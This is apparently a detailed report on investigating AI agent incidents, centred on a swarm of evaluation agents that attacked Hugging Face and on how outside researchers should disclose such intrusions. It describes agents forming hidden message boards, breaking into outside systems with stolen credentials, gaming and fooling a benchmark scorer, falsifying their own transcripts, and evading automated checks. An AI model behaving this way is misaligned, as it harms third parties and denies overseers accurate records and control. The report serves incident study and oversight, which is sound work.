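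It is easier to judge where a request goes than why the agent sent it. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but nothing in their task required them to open accounts, send email or submit code to strangers. A monitor could block those actions outside the range without deciding whether the agent believed it was in a simulation. Some agents would still get through by sending requests via a service that looks harmless, as happened with the scans on urlquery.net. But such a rule would have stopped the most serious July run early, and it produces few false alarms in a test where agents never need to write to outside sites.

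Live monitoring and transcript review are both useful, but an evaluator with limited staff should prioritize live blocking when an agent can reach real people, because transcripts can be reviewed later. AISI has said it will add monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

### Whether tests need the open internet

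The argument for giving agents open internet access during tests is that real attackers have it. They look up vulnerabilities, download tools and read documentation. An agent tested without these resources may fail at a task it could complete for a criminal who provided them, and the developer might then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs. Irregular argues that some scenarios are unrealistic without internet access, and AISI opened the connection for much the same reason.

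Chaos Labs takes the opposite view, that an evaluator has to enforce the scope by technical means because an agent can misread a prompt. The July test supports this view, since AISI was measuring whether agents could break into a simulated network, and everything they needed to attack was inside it. The open connection exposed people on GitHub to a risk they hadn't agreed to. It also damaged the measurement, because agents in supposedly separate runs could find each other's accounts on GitHub, which an evaluator can't reset after every run as it can its own range.

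Evaluators seem able to get most of the benefit of giving agents internet access without most of the risk. They can keep copies of common tools on a local server, or let agents read approved sites but not write to them. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges. It had also granted internet access by default, and will now require a specific reason for it.

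Agents can also escape closed environments, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack, so closing the connection doesn't fully solve the problem. An evaluator may also watch its sandbox less closely if it believes the sandbox is sealed. Irregular's connection stayed open partly because nobody expected it to be open.

A few questions, such as whether an agent will try to deceive strangers, require something like the whole internet. Järviniemi and colleagues used a simulated internet for this, which puts nobody at risk, but the newest models often recognize the simulation. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment, so the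 researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real. An open connection would not fully solve this problem, since Mythos 5 concluded that the real GitHub was part of a simulation. For now, a more realistic simulated internet looks like the more defensible choice. An evaluator that still needs the real internet should limit the test to systems whose owners have agreed to take part.

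## Investigating an incident inside the developer

An evaluator such as AISI can reread every transcript from its own test. But when agents break out during a developer's own training or testing, the developer holds the transcripts, and outsiders need its permission to read them. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, access after the July attack on Hugging Face. They published their findings on 26 August, with enough detail about their methods and the terms of their access for a reader to judge how far to trust the findings.

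### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a flag. From 7 July the company launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Many had impossible tasks. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

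Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one of them left a message in a shared internal system, others replied, and the system became an unsanctioned message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so much of what they did over the next few days was meant to fool that check. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never ran the check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their flags.

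Some of them reasoned that Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running its own code there. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

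About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

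OpenAI had an earlier chance to notice on 4 July, when agents overloaded the same internal system and caused an outage. The company paused some evaluations, dealt with a vulnerability that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the system, which erased an earlier message board. It approved a restart on 7 July, and a day later agents were leaving messages again. The repair had evidently left them able to write to one another.

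OpenAI learned of the attack about a week after it happened. Forlini (2026) describes the sequence in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drawing on OpenAI's 37-page report. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked whether its data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. OpenAI concedes in the report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

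### Agreeing on questions and dates

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised in July to conduct a review with external advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, and to publish a technical report. The outside investigation was separate, and METR and Redwood agreed on its terms with OpenAI on 29 July.

The agreement listed seven questions for the investigators: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. It was a reasonable one, and ExploitGym did contribute, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. That finding also shifts some of the attention from OpenAI's model to a benchmark that others designed.

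OpenAI also set the dates. It chose 26 June as the start because it believed an agent first gained administrator access to the internal system that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. METR could compare the end date with Hugging Face's account and the transcripts, but it could not confirm the start date, which was outside the agreed scope. Forlini gives the period as 7 to 13 July, probably because almost everything the investigators read came from that week.

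Under these limits, the investigators could not examine the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been setting up in training since May, or the agents' compromise of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. They also could not examine the extent of the security breach, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or how the company had handled its own inquiry. The August reports left out the agents' activity on the German wiki as well. Most of the seven questions concern the agents' actions rather than the company's.

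Narrow terms let the investigators answer the questions quickly, and they published four weeks after reaching the agreement. But the absence of a finding on an excluded topic is not evidence that all was well. For example, METR offered no criticism of OpenAI's monitoring because it was not allowed to assess it.

### Three visits and a test for missing data

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators started on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries, all selected by OpenAI. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a complete copy of the board. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions from this material. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August.

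OpenAI had found the early transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. The transcripts could therefore show how the attack worked, but not how many agents took part or what the others were doing.

During the second visit, the investigators measured how much activity was missing from their transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. An investigation that ended on 6 August would therefore have missed most of the attack.

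For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple text search for any agent that had used the main board during the incident and supplied 1,196 transcripts, many of them new. The investigators sampled another 100 messages. This time they traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and another six to an agent in the set, leaving one unexplained. METR concludes that the agents in its data wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board, but that the transcripts cover only a bit over 90% of the activity there because many have small gaps or end early.

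The exact binomial interval used earlier for AISI's runs shows that finding 99 authors out of 100 is compatible with a true share from about 94.6% to almost 100%, so "well over 95%" is slightly more than the sample alone can establish. By the same method, the 93 exact matches are compatible with coverage between 86% and 97%. This fits with a separate estimate that 3% to 4% of activity was lost when the agents' computing environments reset. The data were close to complete for this message board, but agents also passed some files and messages through other channels that the test did not sample.

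Other investigators could reuse the method if they have two records of the same events, including one the developer did not filter. They would sample items from the unfiltered record and count how many appear in the other. They would also do well to ask the developer for everything that matches a simple rule, because a set its staff picked for relevance reflects what the staff already believed had happened.

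The copy of the board contained about 1.2 million entries that followed the agents' naming convention, but agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece as its own entry. Once the investigators put the pieces back together, they had somewhat more than 70,000 messages and files.

### Reading the transcripts with AI agents

METR used AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed teams of other agents. The investigators set up twelve searches across every transcript, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving humans. For each search, an agent marked relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote up their findings. The results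 came to well over a thousand pages, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents to choose what to read.

The analysis agents made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to check, suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

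GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected them. Deception seems a smaller worry than ordinary error, since the model could have written the charitable summaries without intending to deceive. It would be a much more serious worry if future models did try to protect one another. OpenAI could partly check the analysis by running another developer's open-weight model on its own machines, which would avoid sending confidential transcripts to a competitor. People could also read a random sample of the transcripts before seeing the AI's summaries.

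METR's count of about 700 attackers depends much more on the AI readers than its total of about 1,200 agents does. The total closely matches the number of transcripts that the plain text search returned. To count attackers, an AI classifier had to pick out the agents that were attacking Hugging Face or clearly supporting the attack. A stricter or looser definition could therefore change that count, but would hardly affect the total.

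### Checking a transcript that the agent may have altered

At least 96 of METR's transcripts, or 7%, were falsified, and every alteration METR found was a small, obvious test. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search missed at least one known case, the agent that had founded the message board. An earlier, more general search for deception had missed all of these alterations. The investigators did not discover that agents had succeeded until their own third visit, two weeks after they had first expected to finish.

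An investigator can start by looking for results that don't fit the command that supposedly produced them. A command may return text it could not have generated, or finish too quickly. The transcript may show the agent creating a file that didn't exist afterwards. These checks catch crude alterations like the ones METR found, but a more careful agent could produce a result that looks right.

The agent's chain of thought is a second source of evidence. METR's agents discussed tampering openly and seemed to assume that nobody would score their reasoning. A search for agents planning to manipulate their own chains of thought found none. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, so investigators can use the reasoning to choose which transcripts to examine more closely. This only works while agents reason candidly, so it would be unwise to rely on it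 for a model that has learned that people read its thoughts.

In this incident, agents had to take preparatory steps that remained visible in the transcript. An investigator who finds such a step can treat every later result in the transcript as unverified until another record confirms it. This is more cautious than discarding the whole transcript, because it keeps everything before the step, which is still usable.

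The best confirmation comes from a record the agent could not write to, most obviously the affected organisation's server logs. Messages from other agents can also help. If one agent thanks another for a file, the second agent's transcript should show it sending the file. While looking for the author of a message, METR twice found a stretch of activity missing from the transcript. The agent concerned had itself been puzzled by messages it had apparently written but could not remember.

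But agents may be able to alter a record that appears to be outside their reach. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted the message board, which probably would have let them edit or delete messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed anything important, because the agents it studied had tried to delete messages without success and had little reason to do so. METR could not check this, because the transcripts from those days fell outside the agreed dates. An investigator should therefore ask for records of how the evidence was stored, even if those records date from after the incident. A developer can help by copying everything to a separate system as soon as it suspects an intrusion.

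### What the agents wanted

METR concludes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it. The strongest evidence is that the agents could already generate any flag before the attack began, so they had little need for stolen ones. OpenAI's first public account suggested instead that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* repeated this explanation.

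METR also had AI agents label the reasons that 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour gave in their transcripts for joining. Of these attackers, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' runs, and 21 in helping their peers. Attackers could have several reasons, and nearly all were interested in both the scorer and solutions or runs, so the counts do little to distinguish between the explanations. When asked to choose a single main motive, the analysis agent chose the scorer for about 60% of attackers and solutions or runs for roughly 30%. However, the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and an agent might have wanted other runs because they would reveal how the scorer behaved. The figures are consistent with METR's conclusion but add little support for it.

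Knowing what the agents were trying to do matters for prevention. A company that thought its agents were trying to get the answers might restrict access to them, which would not have stopped agents that already had the answers.

METR found that the agents frequently reasoned about evading automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about evading people. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* overstates this finding when it describes the agents as hiding their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers. The clearest attempts to mislead humans were aimed at Hugging Face and other targets. METR can't exclude stronger examples, because the analysis agents read some of this material charitably. Still, its evidence shows agents trying to deceive a scorer, though the same techniques could later have misled a person reading the transcript.

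### Credits, redactions and incentives

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free credits to run the analysis on OpenAI's models. It values the credits at about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. METR used them for the investigation and could not spend them elsewhere, so they are weak evidence of bias, but they show how much the work depended on OpenAI. OpenAI also had to raise the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and turn off the filters that were blocking analysis of hacking. A company could slow an inquiry by refusing either request, even if it left the report unedited.

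OpenAI's right to redact was more direct and covered all non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's statement that OpenAI had made no important unmarked removals was a safeguard. If OpenAI had insisted on deleting a major finding without describing it, METR could have changed the statement, and readers would at least have known that something was missing.

METR's statement offers reassurance about unmarked removals but excludes the marked ones. In those, OpenAI removed the size of agents' budgets, some details of how their environments reset, and some context on how the research model was trained and used. METR says readers don't need the reset details to understand the incident. It does not say this about the context on the model's training, which is the removed information most likely to help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

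OpenAI also allowed METR to include only thirty verbatim excerpts from chains of thought in the public report. METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. The public version paraphrases many of the others, marking the paraphrases with brackets and using a second kind of bracket where METR was unsure of the meaning. Readers can judge the quoted passages for themselves but have to trust METR's interpretation of the rest. At one point METR left out a passage in which an agent reasoned about whether an alteration would fool the scorer, because METR had not chosen it as one of the thirty and was too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

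Some gaps, unrelated to redaction, arose because the investigators finished writing away from OpenAI's premises, without the transcripts. For example, they could not confirm whether an agent that others had pressed to run a risky experiment had run it. Investigators working under similar terms would do well to check every anecdote they might use before they leave.

OpenAI commented on drafts or returned edits four times between 2 and 24 August. In response, METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone. METR says it depends on good relations with developers and was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It says these incentives influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

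Few organisations would volunteer that they were under the pressure METR describes, and knowing about it helps readers judge the report. Such pressure would affect wording more easily than counts of messages or quoted excerpts, so METR's praise for OpenAI as "very forthcoming" deserves less weight than its account of what data it received and when. The pressure could also affect what investigators ask for, which is harder to see. On 3 August METR proposed a broader set of data but said it was happy to proceed without it. OpenAI chose not to provide the broader set, and supplied nearly complete transcripts only after the second draft had shown how much was missing.

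### Access by invitation and access by law

Critics compare these terms with those of an accident investigator. Congress has charged the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, with investigating every civil aviation accident, finding its probable cause and recommending changes, according to the agency's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The NTSB does not need the airline's consent to investigate. Its staff also present their final report at a public meeting, as the NTSB (2026) explained at the close of a hearing on the crash of UPS Flight 2976.

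Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a similar federal body for serious AI incidents. They argued in The Guardian, as Common Dreams reports, that as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so at OpenAI's discretion. Their proposed agency could compel documents and testimony. It would open an investigation only when an incident met clear criteria, and the law would protect some confidential information. According to MacKenzie in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, a coalition had already asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation supported by outside auditors.

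In August, Fortune (2026) published a broader complaint, that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and announced it before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so the claim is only partly right in that case. But Hugging Face could not have explained why hundreds of agents had joined in, because the evidence was inside OpenAI.

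METR's case for voluntary access is that it lets outside researchers start early and see a great deal. METR was at OpenAI nine days after the company found that its agents were responsible, while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. METR received unredacted transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. By Arnold and Llerena's own account, no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to do this, so the realistic alternative in July was no outside investigation of the transcripts. The terms were clearly worth accepting compared with that alternative.

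The terms of METR's investigation are a poor model for a more serious incident. METR was careful partly because the next developer could refuse to invite anyone, which would matter much less if the law required access. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. METR had to accept this, but an agency with compulsory powers might have ordered the company to make the model available under supervision.

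Investigators with legal powers would still depend on the developer in some ways. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators estimated the times from clues in the transcripts, usually to within a minute, though a few estimates may be off by hours. They confirmed their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. An agency with a subpoena would also have lacked these times and needed OpenAI's staff to explain how the systems worked.

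The two approaches are also compatible. Arnold and Llerena want their agency to work with outside experts such as METR. A company could still invite investigators in the first few days, and the agency could take over if the scope was too narrow or the company withheld something important. The weakest arrangement would let a company cite an investigation it had invited as a reason for the agency not to open its own.

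### Finding root causes

METR published a proposal for more thorough investigations the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR didn't regard the July attack as a one-off, because it had already documented 44 incidents in its *Frontier Risk Report* in May, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

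Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were on and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to find out whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour by rewarding it, whether it appeared gradually or suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR thinks this could take weeks or months and accepts that a narrower inquiry may have to come first.

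| Access METR proposed | Access METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week; no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
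| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Removing parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

The August investigation therefore covered much of the first part and little of the second. Several causes remained plausible. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and a lot of time. Citing OpenAI's account, Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. If so, a task in that 22% was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task outside it. This is good evidence that impossible tasks brought agents to the board, but it doesn't explain why they cheated when they could have reported that the task was impossible.

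Training could explain why the agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board. One OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had in some cases been trained to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI also reported that unintended communication between agents rose sharply over the course of training. Training may have rewarded this communication, or the agents may have become better at finding one another as they grew more capable.

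An ablation test, the last item in METR's list, could help decide between these explanations. Developers would train a model without the collaborative tasks, put its agents in a sealed copy of the environment with the same impossible tasks, and see whether they still formed a swarm. If they did, the collaborative training could not be the whole cause. The test would be expensive with a large model and less convincing with a small one, which may be unable to do what the July agents did. Searching the training data is cheaper and would be a sensible first step. If earlier agents had cheated through a message board and received high scores, the transcripts should show it.

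Rerunning the research model on solvable tasks, or with an explicit ban on contacting other agents, would test OpenAI's planned fixes more directly. AISI's researchers were able to do something similar with Mythos 5 because they still had access to it. Shutting a model down after an incident protects outsiders in the short term, but investigators can't check whether a fix would have worked on it unless they can still run it in a sealed environment.

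### Reviews, embedded evaluators and auditors

The review AISI arranged with METR concerns a smaller case. AISI has no commercial model to protect, but the developers whose models it tested may object to publishing the models' chains of thought. METR's report on OpenAI suggests first checking who chose the review's questions and whether the reviewers could examine AISI's own decisions as well as the agents'.

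In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company continuously and so would not have to wait for an invitation after something had gone wrong. On 5 July, three days before the main message board appeared, an evaluator at OpenAI could have asked why agents had overloaded an internal system. To be of much use, an evaluator would need to choose what to examine and be free to publish findings the company disliked. Otherwise the arrangement would differ from the August terms only in lasting longer.

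The White House accord adds an auditor. Audits usually check whether a company has the controls it claims to have and whether they work, while METR was trying to explain a particular event. OpenAI had monitoring in July, but it failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. An auditor who only confirmed that the monitoring existed would have missed the problem. Finding it would have meant testing the monitoring on behaviour like that of the July agents, which requires access to transcripts as well as policies.

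## Reporting a suspected intrusion as an outside researcher

METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's agreement to publish what they had read. A researcher working from public traces doesn't need such agreement, but has to decide whom to tell first, how long to wait and how much detail to publish. Security researchers settled these questions long ago for software flaws, but their answers only partly apply when an AI agent enters somebody's system.

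### How software security discloses a flaw

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a problem before telling the public, usually with a deadline. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a fix and releases it with a short public notice of which versions are affected. The finder then publishes the details. Two international standards describe the vendor's role. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and publishes notices, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and repairs the flaw. A technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5895, covers flaws that several vendors have to fix together.

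The standards set no fixed deadline, so finders choose their own. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after its first report to the vendor. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Delaying publication protects users while the vendor prepares a fix, and the deadline pressures the vendor to act on the report.

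Early reports about AI products show that the outcome of a report depends heavily on the vendor. In early 2023 a researcher told OpenAI and Microsoft about a flaw in their chatbots that could leak a user's data. Microsoft applied a fix that May. OpenAI had no bug bounty (a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws), and the researcher's emails got little response, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

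Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, adapts these rules to AI models. Transluce counts something as a security vulnerability only if it is clearly undesirable, could soon help malicious users do harm, and has a specific technical fix. It generally tells the developer about such a flaw first and publishes within 60 days. It calls most other problems behavioural flaws and decides case by case whether to give notice, depending partly on whether the developer is likely to fix the problem while it stays private.

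Under Transluce's disclosure policy, breaking into a website to answer a statistics question would probably count as a behavioural flaw in an agent, because nobody has a patch for that tendency. But Transluce wrote the policy for flaws it finds in its own evaluations. It provides for notifying developers and the platforms that host their models, but not the website's owner.

### Where an agent incident differs

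An intrusion by an agent usually involves two faults: a weakness in the system the agent entered and the agent's own conduct. The system's owner can repair the weakness like any other, but only the people running or training the agent can change its conduct. They can stop a run in minutes but may need months to train the behaviour out of a model, so a single 90-day deadline is too long for stopping the run and may be too short for retraining.

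OpenAI's notice to Services Australia, the agency whose Medicare statistics service an agent breached in June, shows the risk of reporting a vulnerability and an agent's use of it as a single problem. The company gave notice of "a security vulnerability" found while reviewing its models' activity, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which draws on reporting by Guardian Australia. The email explained that a model had used the weakness to read internal files and write a small test file, but a busy reader could easily have taken it for a routine bug report. OpenAI also sent it to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. The Australian prime minister said that using a public mailbox delayed the responsible minister's briefing by five days, as Whiteman, Gold and Saltman report in *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*. An outside researcher could just as easily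 make an intrusion sound like a routine bug, or report it to a mailbox that isn't closely monitored.

The suspected intrusion may also still be under way when a researcher finds it. In ordinary disclosure, keeping a flaw quiet protects users because few people know about it, but if agents are already exploiting the flaw, this mainly protects whoever is running them.

The operator is often unknown. In Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, volunteers labelled two of their October reports "Model and operator unknown". Even when the model is known, the operator may not be. Another of the volunteers' reports names models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI that tried to get past checks on a US environmental agency's website during runs of a public benchmark. The models' developers could study the behaviour, but only whoever was running the benchmark could have stopped it.

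At least three parties may therefore need notice, and each can do something different with it.

| Recipient | What it can do | What to send | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected organisation | Check its logs and close the weakness | Exact requests, times and network addresses | As soon as the researcher has checked the records |
| Operator, if known | Stop the runs and keep the transcripts | Times, addresses and any names the agents used | The same day if the agents are still active |
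| Hosting company, if the operator is unknown | Identify its customer and forward the notice | Addresses and times | The same day if the agents are still active |
| Service the agents used on the way | Block the misuse and save its own records | How the agents used the service | Before anyone publishes the method |

Many organisations list a security contact in a file called security.txt on their website. If no contact is listed, a national computer emergency response team (CERT) can usually find the right person. The researcher should state in the email's subject line that an AI agent may have entered the system, ask for a reply, and telephone if none comes.

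Researchers should tell the affected organisation early because it may not keep its logs for long. Transluce told the US Department of Education about an attempted database attack 100 days after it happened. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days would already have deleted those from the attempt.

### What the investigators did

AISI told GitHub about its agents' activity before publishing. The two then removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users they had approached, and AISI contacted other affected parties. AISI gave the most complete notice of the cases here, but it had run the agents itself, so it knew what they had done and was responsible for cleaning up after them. It also lost little evidence by removing the material because it held the transcripts. A researcher who has only the public traces should save a copy before telling a service that might delete them.

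Sydney Von Arx and her colleagues did not show OpenAI their report on the German wiki before publishing it. According to Outlook Business, which relays the Reuters story, OpenAI said that the researchers and Reuters had both declined its request to see the report, and that it could not respond meaningfully to findings it had not reviewed. OpenAI evidently knew some of the main claims, because before publication it disputed that the agents' activity was a hacking attempt and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an inquiry. The agents had stopped in June, so withholding the report from OpenAI did not prolong an attack.

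OpenAI made a similar complaint about engineers at the startup Parse, who found nearly a million shortened links that agents had created during the Hugging Face attack. According to DT Next, OpenAI said it had not had a chance to review the engineers' report, but that the activity was consistent with what it was already investigating. An advance copy might not have told OpenAI much, but it could have helped the company correct any errors.

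How much notice Transluce gave is harder to establish. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) states that Transluce told the Department of Education on 25 September about the attempt on the department's civil-rights database and published five days later, on 30 September. But the New York Times article it cites for the department's response is dated 25 September, so the department may have had only hours before the news was public. The department said it had seen no impact on its services.

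It is unclear whether Transluce also notified OpenAI or Library and Archives Canada, the other agency in that report whose website received attack attempts. It is also unclear whom Transluce told before its 23 September report on the University of New Mexico, Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI had informed the Australian government of its agents' activity by then, but the institute may not have had the scan records Transluce was about to publish.

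The Swarmchasers published their preliminary report while the agents querying Amap were still active, and at least one of those agents appears to have read it. The researchers had asked Tencent questions, which it had not officially answered when NDTV reported on the case. It is unclear whether they contacted Tencent or Amap before 4 October. The fleet was busiest that day, so an earlier message to Tencent Cloud might have prevented some of its scans.

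The agents stopped on 8 October and had not returned by 14 October, according to TechRadar. Tencent may have acted on the report, or the evaluation may have finished. Publishing early probably did little harm, because the agents were mostly looking for information about which gate people use at a zoo. Early publication would have been much harder to defend if they had been copying medical records.

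The security company Hunt.io kept closer to ordinary practice in two cases where human attackers were using AI agents. For *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), it notified the affected organisations and national CERTs on 6 July and waited seven days. For *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), it gave its findings to national CERTs under TLP:AMBER, a marking that limits circulation to people who need the information, and held publication until 3 September. Telling the operator first would make no sense in such cases, since an attacker would use the warning to destroy evidence. But a researcher who has seen only a few hostile requests may not yet know whether a criminal or a careless AI company sent them. Until that is clearer, it is safer to tell the affected organisation and the hosting company.

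### Whether to tell the developer first

The best reason to tell a developer is that it may be able to stop the agents. Activity on the German wiki ended the day after visits from addresses registered to OpenAI, which suggests that the company could act quickly once it knew. A developer can also save transcripts it might otherwise delete, and correct a mistake before it spreads. When Tencent replied to the Swarmchasers, for example, it challenged their guess about which model was involved. That correction was self-interested, but readers of the preliminary report would have been better off knowing about it.

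Advance notice can also give someone time to block a method before it becomes public. The wiki posts included ways around OpenAI's network restrictions. If any still worked in September, publishing them was risky, and a private warning could have reduced that risk. Von Arx and her colleagues could have sent OpenAI those posts without sending their report.

Critics of OpenAI doubt that a developer would pass a report on to the people who need it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026) that the company knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack and said nothing until the researchers published, and he concludes that disclosure should be mandatory. Hashim (2026) draws a similar lesson in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* from the weeks that passed before OpenAI told Australia. These cases are good reasons to notify affected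 organisations directly, but weaker reasons to leave out the developer, which may stop its own agents quickly even if it is slow to tell others.

Advance notice can also reduce a researcher's independence. A company that sees a draft can argue over its wording, publish its own account first or threaten legal action. METR's experience with OpenAI suggests that arguments over wording matter even when relations are good. Transluce's policy accounts for legal threats by allowing it to withhold notice from developers that retaliate against researchers or offer them no legal protection.

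Delay also hinders other investigators. Von Arx and her colleagues found the wiki in late August. If they had waited 90 days, their data would have come out in late November. Other researchers used that data to find more sites within hours, and Transluce relied on it to link two of the three hacking attempts it reported to OpenAI. With a 90-day wait, outsiders would have learned much of what they learned in September later or not at all.

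Most of these concerns apply to showing the developer a draft. A researcher can avoid them by sending only the facts the developer needs to act on, which are the times, addresses and agent names, and asking it to stop the runs and keep the transcripts. Shortly before publication, the researcher can send the main claims and ask for comment. If the activity has ended, a day or two is normally enough time for the developer to respond. The researcher can keep technical details that would help someone repeat an attack private for longer, following the kind of disclosure deadline already used in software security.

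In cases like the wiki one, where the agents have stopped and the developer already seems to know, there is little safety reason to give earlier notice. Von Arx and her colleagues were justified in keeping their draft to themselves. The Amap case warranted a same-day message to Tencent Cloud and Amap, whatever the group decided about publication.

OpenAI has since apologised for its handling of the Australian incidents. In *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), it offers to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such behaviour. Any such arrangement should also include a way for outsiders to reach someone at the developer who has the authority to stop a run.

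### What a sound report contains

A report should let a reader check each claim without trusting the person who made it. To do that, it needs at least exact times in one stated time zone and a copy of the raw record. Cable and colleagues do this well for the Department of Education. They link to archived copies of the database attack and of nine odd requests from the 40 seconds before it, and say the purpose of those nine is unclear. They also distinguish volume from severity. Agents made more than 200,000 requests to the site that day, but the report describes one rudimentary, failed attempt at SQL injection.

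A researcher can protect the raw record by computing its cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the record. Publishing the hash on the day of discovery lets others check later that the researcher has not edited the record since then. The hash does not show that the record was accurate when it was made.

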